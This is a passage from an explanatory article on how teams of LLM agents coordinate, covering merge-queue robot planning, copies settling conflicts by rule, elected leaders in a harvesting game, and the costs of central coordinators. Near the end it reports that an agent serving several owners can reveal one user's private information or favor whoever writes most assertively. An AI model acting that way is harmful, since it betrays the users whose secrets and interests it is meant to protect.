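The team that accepted one agent's changes at a time found safe plans in all 40 runs with nine robots. The single agent found safe plans in 39, but its plans were less efficient. On the first map, the single agent cost $0.16 a run and the team cost $0.23. Several single agents working in parallel were faster than this team but found worse plans. When the team instead accepted the best combination of changes, it was about as fast as the parallel agents or faster.

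The team's speed advantage was largest with 18 robots, but the set-up favored the team. The two maps became separate floors of one building, so robots on different floors could not collide, and each team agent saw only its own floor. The single agent had to read about all 18 robots and still changed only one route per answer. Every robot started out standing still, so the single agent needed at least 18 answers to get them all moving.

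These results don't contradict those from the token budget, because this isn't a team of equals acting freely; a checking program sees the whole plan and can reject any change. Without reports about the other agents' robots, the team almost always failed, and only two of its 20 runs with nine robots ended safely. The robots also stand still until planning ends, whereas a courier or an overnight job uses up time and money while its agent decides. *COOP²*'s temporary channels are meant to catch conflicts before agents act in a world that keeps changing.

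### Settling conflicts by rule

Identical agents can sometimes settle a conflict without a leader or a discussion. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) gave separate copies of one model the same information about the situation and every agent's ranking of the possible goals. When two agents wanted the same goal, each copy decided on its own how to resolve the conflict. Across 8,511 conflicts, for five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed with each other in the first round more than 90 per cent of the time.

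The similarity that makes copies crowd one charger can also help them agree on who uses it. If A and B each answer "Which charger should I use?", they clash when they give the same answer. They can avoid this by each answering "Which of us should use this charger?", because giving the same answer then means they agree. Private random numbers can also separate two copies, but the result doesn't depend on which courier needs the charger more.

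Assigning jobs in advance prevents many conflicts. In a second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let their programming agents choose their own jobs. The median speedup over one agent was 0.88, so the typical team took about 14 per cent longer than a single agent. When jobs were assigned in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. But with fixed assignments, one slow agent can hold up the rest.

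A leader can also supply a rule without enforcing it. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested a shared stock that regrows after each round. If the stock doubles, the group can take half of it every time without running it down. Candidates proposed harvesting policies, the other agents elected one of them, and everyone decided privately how much to take. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare score by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent. But the groups with elections included four candidates with distinct social values, while the leaderless groups had only neutral members, so the policy may not account for the whole gain.

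### What central control costs

A coordinator has to keep the whole team's state in one context, which for eight couriers means eight positions, batteries and sets of orders. If it made a separate call for each courier's action, it would make as many calls as eight couriers acting on their own, and each call could include up to eight times as much text about the fleet. It could make fewer calls by moving several couriers at once, but it would still have to track all eight.

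A coordinator can make more mistakes as the group grows. In robot tasks, *DynaHMRC* (2026) found that a central planner performed worse with more robots and longer contexts, while a decentralized system remained stable. In one failure, the planner misjudged the team's progress and left every robot idle, whereas the same mistake by an ordinary team member would idle only that member.

Central control also removes discussion, and some models seem to perform worse without it. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found that giving one agent all the observations usually improved results, but lowered them for GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.7 on a task-allocation problem.

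However, a coordinator doesn't necessarily use more computation. Running Paliskara and colleagues' 74 scenarios outside the merge queue once with every arrangement takes 5.4 billion tokens. An Opus 5 talking team uses about 3.4 billion of these, more than all the other arrangements combined.

When the agents have different owners, the coordinator must also distinguish the owners' interests and keep each owner's secrets from the others. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how an agent serving several people can mix up who asked for what, reveal private information, or favor whoever writes most assertively. Such an agent needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts between users, which training with one user at a time doesn't provide.

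The owners may also refuse to hand over control. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents with separate owners, starts from the fact that no owner has authority over the others' agents. A company with eight couriers can appoint a coordinator, but eight people with one courier each would all have to agree to one. Some might refuse because the plan that earns the most in total may leave them with nothing.
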